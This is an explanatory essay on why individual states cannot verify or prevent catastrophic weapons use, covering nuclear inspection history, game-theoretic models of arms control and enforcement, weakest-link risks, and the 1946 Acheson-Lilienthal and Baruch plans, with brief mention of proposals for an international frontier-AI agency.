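# Why some catastrophic risks cannot be verified or managed by individual states: the argument for global institutions

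## The argument and its terms

Some technologies could do enormous damage, and a country cannot make itself safe from them by giving them up, because others could still use them against it. Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Chemical and biological weapons raise the same problem, and many people think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) does too. Some people respond by calling for global institutions. They argue that no state acting alone can confirm that others have given up a catastrophic weapon, or stop every government and group from using one, so these tasks need an institution above the state.

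The problem is easiest to see in nuclear disarmament. Suppose two rivals agree to scrap all their nuclear weapons, and one has just taken apart its last bomb. It needs a way to know whether the other has done the same.

It could start by looking. Spy satellites can count missiles, launchers and bombers, which is one reason why arms control treaties have mostly limited those, as the arms control scholar Steve Fetter explained in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (1998). Diplomats call satellites, seismometers and other sensors that watch a state from outside its territory *national technical means*. A state that relies on its own means, without the other side's help, practises *unilateral verification*. (This is different from disarming unilaterally. A state can check on a rival alone without giving up anything itself.)

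The bombs are much harder to count. Several would fit in a garage, and crews assemble, move, store and dismantle them under cover. In 1992 the CIA put the Russian stockpile at 30,000 weapons, plus or minus 5,000. Russia's atomic energy minister later said the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, which made Fetter doubt even the CIA's wide margin.

Errors of this size are tolerable when both sides own tens of thousands of weapons, but not when states are supposed to have none. Ford pointed out in The New Atlantis (2010) that an uncertainty of sixteen warheads mattered little between the United States and Russia at the time, but that sixteen secret warheads, or perhaps even one, would have enormous military importance if no other state had any.

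### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Some technologies let one actor harm everyone.
2. Restraint is safe only if a state can check that others are holding back too.
3. A state cannot see enough from outside, and it has no right to look inside.
4. A state cannot police other states' territory.
5. So checking and prevention need a body with worldwide reach.

"Everyone" in the opening step is a slight exaggeration. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, reserve the term "global catastrophic risk" for events that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population. A single atomic bomb would kill far fewer. But people usually make the argument about weapons that could destroy one foreign city, and it is nearly as strong at that scale.

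The claim about restraint is a matter of degree. No treaty is perfectly verifiable, and Fetter requires only that the parties be able to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. How large a violation must be to count as significant, and how early it must be detected, depend on how much the parties fear each other, so a check that satisfies two friendly states may be useless to two enemies.

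The claim about looking inside combines a fact, illustrated by the garage full of warheads, with a rule of law. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless custom or a treaty permits it. A state can therefore agree to *on-site inspection*, a check by foreign or international inspectors inside its borders.

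South Africa secretly dismantled a small nuclear arsenal around 1990 and announced this in 1993. Fetter counts six bombs, while the former inspector Robert Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts seven devices. South Africa then gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a history of the programme, access to any relevant site and permission to interview the people who had worked on it. The IAEA usually works on *safeguards*, the accounting, cameras and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Its inspectors easily confirmed that the declared weapons were gone. They found it much harder to confirm that South Africa had declared everything, because its uranium enrichment plant had kept poor records of its waste. In the end they relied largely on handwritten operating logs, which they judged authentic.

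That was a tiny programme run by a government with little reason to cheat. The uncertainties are much greater for larger arsenals. When the United States added up fifty years of its own plutonium, it could account for 2.8 tonnes less than it had acquired, enough for about 700 bombs at the 4 kilograms per bomb that Fetter assumes. He found no evidence that any had been lost or stolen, and attributes most or all of the gap to errors in measurement and record-keeping, but a foreign inspector would have to take that on trust. On his figures from the 1990s, a 5 percent uncertainty in the American or Russian stockpile of bomb material corresponds to some 5,000 weapons.

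So the disarming state in the opening question could not know for certain, and a global institution would not entirely change this. Fetter thinks it highly unlikely that even an international inspectorate could prove that the United States or Russia had not kept a dozen bombs in a basement. Such a cache would probably be discovered only if someone who knew about it talked.

The claim about policing is generally true, except when a state consents or there is a war. In 1994 the United States removed about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make a simple bomb, from Kazakhstan with its consent. But no state can count on consent everywhere, and the places where it is missing are the worrying ones. The danger there is *rogue deployment*, the use or release of a catastrophic weapon or technology by a state outside an agreement or by a group that no government controls.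 A *non-state actor* is a person, company or group that does not act for a government.

### Three tasks and four levels

People who make this argument often conflate three tasks that require different powers. Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping its promise. Prevention means stopping the harm before it happens, for instance by guarding uranium or arresting a bomb-maker. Enforcement means responding to a known violation, with measures ranging from sanctions to force.

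A body can be good at one of these and bad at another. IAEA safeguards, as Fetter described them, aim for a 90 percent chance of detecting the loss of enough material for a first bomb, and for detection within a month if the material is already separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Detection gives other governments time to react, but it does not physically stop anyone. How much time they have depends on the *breakout time*, which is how long a state needs to obtain the forbidden capability after deciding to break an agreement. Inspectors who find no violation also cannot tell what the government will do next year. Political scientists call this a *commitment problem*, meaning that the state cannot make a promise that others can rely on it to keep.

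Enforcement can fail after verification has succeeded. In a 2010 Carnegie Endowment reply to commentators on their work about abolishing nuclear weapons, Perkovich and Acton noted that even perfect verification would leave the problem of deterring and defeating a state that chose to break the ban. States can also use force regardless of what inspectors find. According to Kelley, the IAEA could thoroughly document by 2003 that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind, but the invasion still went ahead.

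The tasks affect one another. Acton (2011), in *Verification Challenges*, argues that imperfect checks may be good enough if punishment is swift, certain and effective, since a would-be cheater then risks more even when the chance of discovery is small. He thought the international response to violations at the time fell far short of this.

A single state, two rivals together, a coalition, or a *global institution* can attempt each task. A global institution is a standing body open to all states, with its own staff and powers, which range from inspection to ownership and enforcement.

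| Level | Verifying | Preventing | Enforcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | Satellites, sensors, spies | Guards and police on its own soil | Its own sanctions or forces |
| Two rivals | Exchanges of data and mutual inspections | Each controls its own weapons and territory | Each can threaten to rearm |
| A coalition | Shared intelligence and joint inspections | Common export controls | Joint sanctions or war |
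| A global body | Inspectors with treaty rights in every member state | Worldwide rules on material, or ownership of it | Collective sanctions or force |

The steps before the conclusion reject only the top row. They show that one state cannot verify or manage these risks alone, but not that the whole world must do it together. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, agreed to exchange data on their long-range missiles and inspect each other's sites without a global inspectorate. Fetter imagined warhead inspections starting between the same two countries, then expanding to the other three recognised nuclear powers, with the IAEA or another agency taking over at some point. On that plan, the early stages of disarmament can go ahead without a global body.

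### What the last step still needs

The argument needs at least two more premises to get from the claim that states cannot manage these risks alone to the claim that managing them requires global institutions. One is that anyone left out can cause the harm. The other is that no coalition can reach everyone.

Whether an outsider can cause the harm depends on the technology. If one careless or hostile participant is enough, the world faces a *weakest-link problem*, in which everyone's safety depends on whoever is least careful. Nuclear weapons fit this description only partly, because they require kilograms of material that is difficult and expensive to produce, and a pact among the few states that have them would already cover most of the immediate danger. The premise would be much stronger for a weapon that a handful of people could make from common supplies, which is the central possibility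 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019).

Coalitions can do more than the argument tends to suggest. In 2003 Libya gave up a secret nuclear programme that American and British intelligence had been watching, and the IAEA inspected it using information from those two governments. The Security Council had passed no resolution on the programme. This looks like a success for two well-informed states, with the IAEA in a supporting role.

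Even so, Western governments urged the IAEA to investigate, and according to Kelley there was a wish for the inspections to look international rather than like the work of one or two states hostile to Libya. The IAEA supplied credibility as well as expertise. The five steps leave out credibility, which may be the better argument for a global body. Other countries have good reason to distrust evidence that comes only from a rival's spies. Fetter similarly argues that, in disarmament, if only a few countries have the best intelligence, the rest will expect them to use it for their own purposes. A coalition also has to pay for protection that outsiders get for free. How badly this *free riding* undermines cooperation depends on the payoffs to each state and the chance that others hold back too.

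The argument also requires that a global body could do what a coalition cannot, which advocates tend to assume. Borders limit a global body too. The United Nations Charter rests on the sovereign equality of all member states and gives the organisation no authority to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The exception is enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which lets the Security Council order sanctions or force. An inspector from a global agency therefore usually needs the host state's consent, just as a foreign government's inspector does, though a state may consent more readily to an agency that inspects everyone.

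Rhodes and Kemp found that the governance of catastrophic risks in 2019 was fragmented. Institutions often lacked clear means of enforcement, and no central body coordinated responses. This finding is consistent with both the advocates' view that stronger institutions are needed and the sceptics' view that states are unwilling to hand over much more power.

### Who has made the argument

The argument predates the first atomic test. In June 1945, a group of scientists on the atomic project sent the Secretary of War the Franck Report, which considered how the United States might protect itself alone. It argued that secrecy would fail within a few years, since foreign physicists already understood the basic science. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the Earth's land, almost certainly had reserves of its own. Building more bombs than anyone else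 would not prevent a surprise attack, and might tempt a frightened rival to strike first.

The remaining option was international control. The scientists wrote that no nation could "stake its whole existence on trust in other nations' signatures", and they accepted that real controls would require every country to give up some sovereignty. They outlined two possible systems. An international board could ration uranium ore, with its own agents at the mines, so that no country got enough to make explosives on a large scale. Or countries could produce as much uranium as they liked while inspectors tracked every pound. Obstructing the inspectors would amount to renouncing the agreement, but the scientists did not say how other states should respond.

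The following year the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) went further and proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The latest advocates want an international agency for *frontier AI*, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and often take the IAEA as their model. Many of their proposals depend on tracking *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train or run an AI system, counted in operations or in chips. Chips would then play roughly the part that uranium plays in the nuclear case. How well that comparison holds is a factual matter, and the same goes for the older comparisons between bombs, gases and germs. Five questions help to test them:

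1. Who can cause the harm: a few governments, any government, or a small private group?
2. What is visible from outside the territory where the work goes on?
3. Who checks, and with whose consent?
4. Who enforces the rule when somebody breaks it?
5. What happened?

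## Why states with a common interest still fail to hold back

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that the world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 percent of world output. Much of that spending cancels out. If two rivals each build a hundred missiles, neither has clearly gained on the other, and both are poorer. They would do better to agree not to build them, but states rarely make such agreements. An institution can help only if it addresses the reasons they don't.

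### Two games

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build a new weapon or hold back, without seeing the other's decision. If both hold back, each gets 4, and if both build, each gets 2. A state that holds back while the other builds gets 0. These numbers are invented, and the problem the states face depends on the score for building while the other holds back.

| A state's score if it... | Other state holds back | Other state builds |
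|---|---|---|
| Holds back (both games) | 4 | 0 |
| Builds (first game) | 3 | 2 |
| Builds (second game) | 5 | 2 |

In the first game, building alone is worth 3, less than the 4 each state gets from mutual restraint. Perhaps the weapon is expensive and neither state wants to dominate the other. Each would hold back if it knew the other would too. Let *p* be the probability a state assigns to the other holding back. Holding back then scores 4*p* on average, and building scores 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is at least as good as building once *p* reaches two-thirds.

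In this game, a state that is 60 percent confident that its rival will hold back will build, while a state that is 70 percent confident will not, even though both want the same thing. Inspectors who raised a government's confidence from 60 to 70 percent would change its decision, so verification can be enough without any punishment.

In the second game, building alone is worth 5. A state now does better by building whether it is certain its rival will hold back (5 against 4) or certain its rival will build (2 against 0). Both therefore build and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Barrett (1999), an economist who studies international cooperation, considers decentralised decisions fatal to the common good when states play it only once. Greater confidence in the rival doesn't help, so building alone has to be made less attractive.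 A penalty of 2 would lower its score from 5 to 3, which turns the second game into the first, where each state still needs to be two-thirds confident that the other will hold back.

In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the same kind of game to show that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited does them little harm and exploiting others gains them little. With catastrophic weapons, a state that holds back alone might not survive. If that outcome scored −20 instead of 0 in the first game, the confidence a state needs that the other will hold back would rise from 67 percent to about 96 percent. Checks that give enough confidence for an agreement on tanks may therefore give far too little for one on nuclear weapons.

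Confidence that other states will hold back is also hard to build. Measures that make one state safer tend to make others less safe, which political scientists call the *security dilemma*. A government that builds missiles to deter an attack knows its own motives, but its neighbour sees only the missiles. Jervis argued that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Border forts, for example, can't be used to invade, but a nuclear missile looks much the same whether its owner means to retaliate or to strike first.

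Both games assume that each state prefers mutual restraint to a race, but a state that expects to win may prefer to race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control, mocks American academics for imagining that hostile governments will limit the weapons on which their political goals depend. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, also thinks that we should ask why adversaries negotiate at all before asking how to enforce a deal. These warnings are fair, because an inspectorate can only reassure states that already share an interest in restraint.

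### The price of cheating

For states in the second game, a simple condition describes when an agreement will hold:

chance of detection × loss if caught ≥ gain from cheating

The loss includes everything that a cheater suffers once others find out, including any advantage they take back from it. In the second game the gain is 1, the difference between 5 and 4. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, the loss must be at least 2. If it is 90 percent, a loss of about 1.1 is enough, and if it is 10 percent, the loss must be 10. This is why Acton could argue that weak inspections may suffice when punishment is strong. (The condition also assumes that the cheater calculates. A desperate government might take worse odds.)

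Inspectors mostly affect the chance that a cheater is caught. How much the cheater then loses depends on other governments, and punishing it is a burden on them. A country that joins a trade embargo loses customers, and a country that threatens force may have to use it. If the cheater backs down, everyone is safer, including the countries that kept trading with it. Economists call such a benefit a *public good*. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, Whiteside (2009) explains that one person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and that typically nobody can keep others from enjoying it. The lighthouse is the classic example.

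Free riding on enforcement can undo an agreement. Suppose a state would gain 1 by cheating, inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching it, and ten other states have promised sanctions that would each add 0.3 to its loss. If all ten keep their promise, the sanctions total 3 and the expected loss is 1.5, which is more than the state would gain. If five of them quietly keep trading, the expected loss falls to 0.75, and the state is better off cheating. Inspectors could make up the difference by raising the chance of detection to 67 percent. But if only three states impose sanctions, the loss is 0.9, so the state gains from cheating even if it is certain to be caught.

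Governments may also go easy on a violator to save the agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy claims that the US government is typically reluctant to call out violations or act seriously on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. The institute is a partisan in this debate, but the incentive is real, because a government that denounces a violation may lose the treaty and any access its inspectors had.

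A global body has the same problem if it relies on its members to impose sanctions, because each of the ten states is still tempted to leave that to the others.

### When safety depends on the least careful

Free riding is worse for some public goods than for others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, argued that its severity depends on how individual contributions combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper on computer security, the economist Varian illustrates this with a city under attack. If the strength of the wall comes from all the builders' combined work, the city's safety depends on total effort. If the enemy can climb over the lowest stretch, it depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the best single effort.

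Barrett sorts global public goods in much the same way. A system for deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort good, because one rich country could build it and save everyone. That country might prefer that somebody else paid, but it needs no treaty to go ahead. Sanctions are closer to a total-effort good, since a large economy can partly make up for small ones that stay out. In a weakest-link problem, no country can make up for another's carelessness. If one laboratory lets a deadly germ escape, precautions at the others cannot undo the release.

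If 190 states each had a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a global disaster, and these risks were independent, the chance that none did so in a given year would be 0.999 to the power of 190, or about 82.7 percent. That leaves a 17.3 percent chance of disaster every year, even though each state alone looks very safe. Eliminating one state's risk would lower the total only to 17.2 percent, while halving every state's risk would lower it to 9.1 percent.

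This example clearly shows why one state cannot protect itself by being careful at home. It is a much weaker argument for including every state, because it assumes that the danger is spread evenly. Suppose ten states each carry a risk of 1.88 percent and the other 180 carry none. The total is still 17.3 percent, but an agreement among those ten governments could deal with all of it. The calculation also assumes that accidents in different countries are independent. If the same conditions tend to cause accidents in many countries at once, the disasters would cluster in bad years, and the chance of at least one in a given year would be lower.

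The illustration is also milder than a strict weakest-link problem, because each state's improvement helps a little. Cornes (2007) treats Hirshleifer's cases as the extremes of a range, with "weaker link" problems falling between those where total effort matters and those where only the weakest link does. Most real dangers probably fall within that range.

Hirshleifer found that, compared with ordinary public goods, too little effort is less of a problem in weakest-link cases and more of a problem in best-effort cases. In a weakest-link case, anyone who slacks off lowers the result for everyone, including themselves, so nobody can free ride on the rest. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments, though the experimental setting differs from that of governments deciding about weapons.

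This makes the weakest-link problem resemble the first game. A state will match the others' care if it expects them to be careful, and otherwise will see no point in trying. In Varian's model, many outcomes are stable, from no effort up to the level that suits the least motivated participant. If participants act in turn and can see what others did before them, they reach the best of these, which suggests a few states could improve the result by openly acting first.

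The least motivated participant still limits the group's reliability. Varian finds that adding participants does no harm if they are identical, but lowers reliability if care is more burdensome for some than for others, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom it is especially burdensome. The world's governments differ enormously in wealth and competence, so the second result seems to be the relevant one.

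Richer countries can raise the limit by paying for care that a poor country cannot afford. Varian also shows that a common standard can work if anyone who falls below it has to compensate the others when the system fails. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) similarly finds that suitable institutional arrangements can increase cooperation on weaker-link goods and can be self-enforcing, meaning that members have reason to stick to them. This is a decent case for an international body that sets standards and helps countries meet them. But Varian's rule relies on a court that can make the careless party pay, and after a global catastrophe there may be nobody to collect from. The rule also would not deter a group that wants the catastrophe.

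### What inspectors give away

Governments seldom let a rival's inspectors go wherever they like, even though this could ease mistrust by proving that they are not building a weapon. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a *transparency–security trade-off*: an inspection thorough enough to reassure the rival may also show the rival how to attack.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches and can respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war. The first state can stay closed, leaving the watcher with only satellites and spies, or it can open up. If it opens up, the monitoring must catch cheating often enough to deter it, but must not reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the bargain.

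A deal is possible only if inspections can be thorough enough to deter cheating without exposing the inspected state to attack. Suppose that deterrence requires at least an 80 percent chance of detection, but any inspection with more than a 60 percent chance would expose the state to attack. No level of inspection works, even though both sides would gain from a deal. A new sensor that detects the banned weapon and little else might raise the safe maximum to 85 percent, and the two sides could then agree on any level between 80 and 85 percent.

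The obstacle is a commitment problem on both sides. The inspected state cannot make its promise not to arm believable without letting inspectors in, and the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what they see. Coe and Vaynman's main model has one state that might arm, but they show in an appendix that their main results hold when both states might arm.

In this model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because, with perfect monitoring, a state whose rival cheats is no worse off than if it had made no deal and the rival had armed anyway. But the model also assumes that a state can arm only modestly before its rival can react. That assumption fits battleships much better than a technology that a state could perfect in a week.

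Iraq is the most vivid case. After the Gulf War of 1991 it obstructed inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Meanwhile the United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents to overthrow him. Inspectors needed to see his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the offices of the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected him personally. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

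Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The claim about inspections is convincing, but the claim about the war is more doubtful, because Kelley's account of the IAEA's work in Iraq suggests that Washington wanted more than better information, at least on the nuclear side.

The evidence from the years between the world wars is less dramatic but perhaps cleaner, because the same governments succeeded with one kind of weapon and failed with others. The great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could easily watch the shipyards. They could not agree on armies or air forces, because states could quickly mobilize conscripts and convert commercial aircraft factories to military use, so checking would have required inspectors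 on the ground. The Allies had run such inspections in defeated Germany, and even the French admitted that they worked. Britain would not accept them at home because its military stocks were dangerously low, and ministers feared that if France saw "the bareness of the cupboard", it would stop believing in British protection.

Coe and Vaynman report the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This share shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, and other scholars have put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object to agreements largely because the other side refuses any inspection intrusive enough to satisfy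 them.

Coe and Vaynman accept that an international inspectorate could in principle solve the problem by looking anywhere it needed to and reporting only whether a state was complying, so that neither side learned the other's secrets. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors. A state may fear that they will cover up for its rival, or that the rival's spies will get into the team. Iraq had grounds for the second fear, because the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams of UNSCOM, a United Nations commission. One of the best examples of the trade-off therefore comes from a case in which an international body was already doing the inspecting. According to Coe and Vaynman, better sensors and more open societies should also ease the trade-off, and neither requires a global institution.

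### Cooperation without a central authority

The games so far are played once, but states deal with each other year after year. Many political scientists consider this the main reply to the claim that cooperation needs an authority above the state. In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists*, Axelrod (1981) studied how self-interested players can come to cooperate when they play a Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with no central authority. Robert Keohane argued in the 1980s that international institutions can support this kind of cooperation without ruling over states, mainly by giving them better information about each other and making their reputations matter.

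The second game shows how repetition works. Suppose both states hold back for as long as the other does, and build forever after the first violation. Let *w* be the weight that a government gives next year compared with this year. Holding back is worth 4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth 5 this year and 2 in every later year, or 5 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). The two are equal when *w* is one-third, and above that holding back is better. At a weight of 0.9 it is worth 40, against 23 for cheating. Most governments surely care about next year at least a third as much as this one, so the condition looks easy to meet. (It makes cooperation possible, not certain. Two states that both expect a race will still get one.)

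But this calculation assumes that the victim notices within a year. If a violation stays hidden for five years, the cheater collects 5 each year, and the weight needed rises from a third to about 0.80. After ten hidden years it is about 0.90. Inspectors are therefore useful even when no authority can punish violators, because early detection lets states punish each other while it still matters.

Retaliation is also easier between two states than among many. If one of two rivals cheats, the other can do the same, which punishes only the cheater. In an agreement among 190 states, a government that responds to one violation by abandoning its own restraint endangers the 188 others that complied. Trade agreements avoid this problem because a country can close its market to the offender alone.

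The reply fails when a single defection leaves nobody able to respond. If the cheater then gets 5 every year from then on, cheating is worth 5/(1 − *w*) and restraint 4/(1 − *w*), so cheating is better at every possible weight. Nuclear rivals whose forces could survive a first strike are not in this position, since the victim can still hit back. States that had given up all their nuclear weapons might be, and some people fear that a decisive lead in advanced AI would also leave rivals unable to respond.

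Irreversible accidents cause a related problem. At the 17.3 percent yearly risk in the earlier illustration, the world has only about a 15 percent chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, so states may not have the long future that was supposed to deter them from cheating. Where punishment would come too late, protection has to be in place beforehand, either by lengthening the breakout time or by keeping the dangerous material out of national hands altogether. Both measures would demand much more of states than letting inspectors in.

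## The 1946 plan for international ownership of atomic energy

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed an international Atomic Development Authority to keep dangerous material out of national hands. The US State Department published it in March 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, chaired the committee that asked for it. David Lilienthal, who ran a government electricity agency, led the five consultants who wrote it. The others were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and Chester Barnard, Charles Thomas and Harry Winne, from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

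Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. The consultants expected this monopoly to end within five to twenty years whatever the US government did, so they looked for an arrangement that would still protect people once other countries knew how to make the bombs.

### Why inspection alone seemed hopeless

Like most people who had thought about the problem, the consultants first considered a system of inspection. Under this system, every country would promise not to build bombs but could develop atomic energy for other purposes, and international inspectors would check that it kept its promise.

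Bombs and power stations need much the same materials and facilities. Both start with uranium ore. A separation plant can then concentrate the rare form of uranium that explodes, or a reactor can turn the common form into plutonium. Either product can go into a power station or a bomb. If states may lawfully own mines, separation plants and reactors, inspectors learn almost nothing from finding one. They have to work out how the owner intends to use the product, and they have to watch every stage, because material could go missing at any of them.

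*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cited an estimate that one diffusion plant, a factory that separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to read the instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. The consultants doubted that good people would take such a dreary job, and they thought Americans would find the inspectors as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also worried that an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science and not know which new processes to look for.

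The consultants put most weight on rivalry between states. A government that knows its neighbour could convert a reactor to military use will want a reserve of its own, and this fear gives it a reason to cheat. Lawful national plants make each state less confident that the others will hold back from making weapons, and inspectors have to restore that confidence while the people they inspect may be trying to deceive them. The consultants concluded unanimously that a ban backed only by inspection "holds no promise of adequate security".

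This was mainly a prediction about how governments would behave, and the consultants had little evidence for it. Nobody had inspected a nuclear industry, so their only precedents were much milder cases of one organisation inspecting another.

### Ownership and danger signals

They proposed taking all the dangerous work away from states. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, another possible source of bomb material. It would run the mines, refineries, separation plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could still run research reactors and, later, power stations, under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority.

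The consultants thought international ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever they say the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls this a "red light", and more often a *danger signal*. The consultants wanted such signals to be unambiguous and early enough for other nations to act.

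Suppose that a hundred countries each run a lawful reactor and that one of them is secretly diverting plutonium. Each year, inspectors have a 50 percent chance of noticing something wrong at that country's reactor, and measurement errors cause false alarms at 5 percent of the others. In an average year, this produces about five false alarms and half a true one, so only one alarm in eleven is real. Governments would hesitate to risk war over an alarm that was probably false. Under the 1946 plan, only the Authority could own reactors, so any reactor owned by someone else would itself be a violation.

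Ownership would not have removed the errors at the Authority's own plants, where an employee might still have smuggled material out for his home government. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that an owner could design its plants, and even choose which ores to mine, to make the accounts easy to audit. The consultants expected secret programmes to be too big to hide, because making a bomb required so many large and unusual operations, starting with mining. The Authority would therefore need systematic, large-scale inspections only to control raw materials, but for that it would need a permanent right to send geologists into any region of any country.

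Ownership also dealt with the staffing problem. Engineers who developed reactors for the Authority would visit licensed reactors to give advice, and would notice anything odd there.

The plan's weak point was the line it drew between dangerous and safe work. The consultants thought that the Authority could "denature" its fuel by adding something that made it unsuitable for bombs but left it usable in power stations. Wu (1972) found in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, that nobody had yet shown this to work in practice. Without denaturing, licensed power stations would have held bomb material, and the Authority would have had to run them all itself or go back to inspecting them. Prospectors also found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, so owning all of it would have been a larger job than the consultants thought.

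### What would follow a seizure

Each of the Authority's plants would have to be in some country, and that country could seize it. The consultants did not expect guards to prevent this. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that a United Nations force might be desirable but could be little more than a token.

The Authority's charter would spread its plants and stockpiles among the nations, so that if one government seized those on its territory, other governments could take over those on theirs. Stockpiles would stay small, and designers would make the plants hard to convert to weapons production. With these safeguards, the consultants estimated, a government that seized the plants and stockpiles would need a year or more to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

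Wu recounts how one participant imagined the plan working. The ruler of "Ruritania" sends soldiers to throw the Authority's staff out of a plant and puts his scientists to work on a bomb. Building it takes about a year, and before they finish, the other member countries go to war with conventional weapons and bomb the plant.

The Authority would have verified compliance and lengthened the breakout time, but other states would still have had to do any fighting. To balance the plants among countries, the Authority would also have had to build dangerous plants in countries that had none. Each of those countries could then have made bombs about a year after seizing its plants. This would have been an improvement only if those countries would otherwise have built such plants themselves.

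### Baruch's changes

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The consultants declined to stay on as his advisers, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him.

Baruch weakened the proposal for international ownership of mines. A mining engineer on his team doubted that anyone could manage all the world's uranium, and mining executives lobbied against the idea. Another adviser argued that countries whose important mines yielded uranium as a by-product would never hand them over. Baruch therefore spoke of the Authority's "dominion" over raw materials. It would own the uranium once it was mined, but nations could run the mines. This abandoned much of the original logic, because a national uranium mine would no longer be a violation in itself, and inspectors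 would again have to check where the ore went.

Baruch's better-known change concerned punishment for violators. Lilienthal conceded that the original plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. In his opening speech to the commission on 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch argued that terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. He demanded that punishment be swift and certain, and proposed that no member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

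To deter cheating, the consultants had raised the chance of detection, and Baruch was trying to raise the loss that follows. He had found a real gap, because a great power that cheated could veto any Council action against it, however certain the evidence.

But removing the veto would not have provided an army to enforce a punishment. Punishing a great power would probably have meant war, and governments willing to fight might have claimed self-defence under the United Nations Charter. An American memorandum suggested widening the definition of an armed attack to include some preparations for an atomic one. The United States had itself been unwilling to give up its veto over the use of force when it helped to draft the Charter in 1945, and a Senate committee defended that veto again in 1948. According to Wu, the former State Department official Bernhard Bechhoefer thought Baruch's demand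 to remove the veto gave the Soviet Union the wrong reason to oppose the plan, because the two sides ended up arguing about the United Nations instead of atomic control.

### The Soviet reply

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) based on atomic energy. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, states would ban the making and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and pass laws within six months to punish violators. Any country could sign. A system of control would follow, but Gromyko left its form vague.

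In July he told a committee of the commission that the Security Council could impose sanctions, as N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported. But the Soviet Union would have kept its veto over them. He also complained that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic visits to declared plants but refused to let inspectors stay permanently, and their proposals barely addressed hidden plants.

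The two governments therefore wanted to do things in opposite orders, and each order left one of them exposed.

| | American order | Soviet order |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | The Authority surveys and takes control of raw materials | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Later steps | The United States gives up its plants and bombs, at dates still to be negotiated | States agree on control and inspection |
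| Exposed in between | The Soviet Union, open to surveyors and without a bomb | The United States, without its bombs and unable to check on Soviet work |

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because they thought doing so would build distrust into the plan, but Acheson's committee insisted. One of its members, the scientific adviser Vannevar Bush, pointed out that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a huge army, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union stronger.

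*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that if the scheme collapsed at any time during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position, because it would still have atomic plants on its soil. Soviet readers of the published text could infer that Moscow would be at a disadvantage. The report also required that a nation "such as the United States" remain relatively secure if the plan failed. With plants spread around the world, the finished system might have met that test for several powers, but the transition met it only for the United States.

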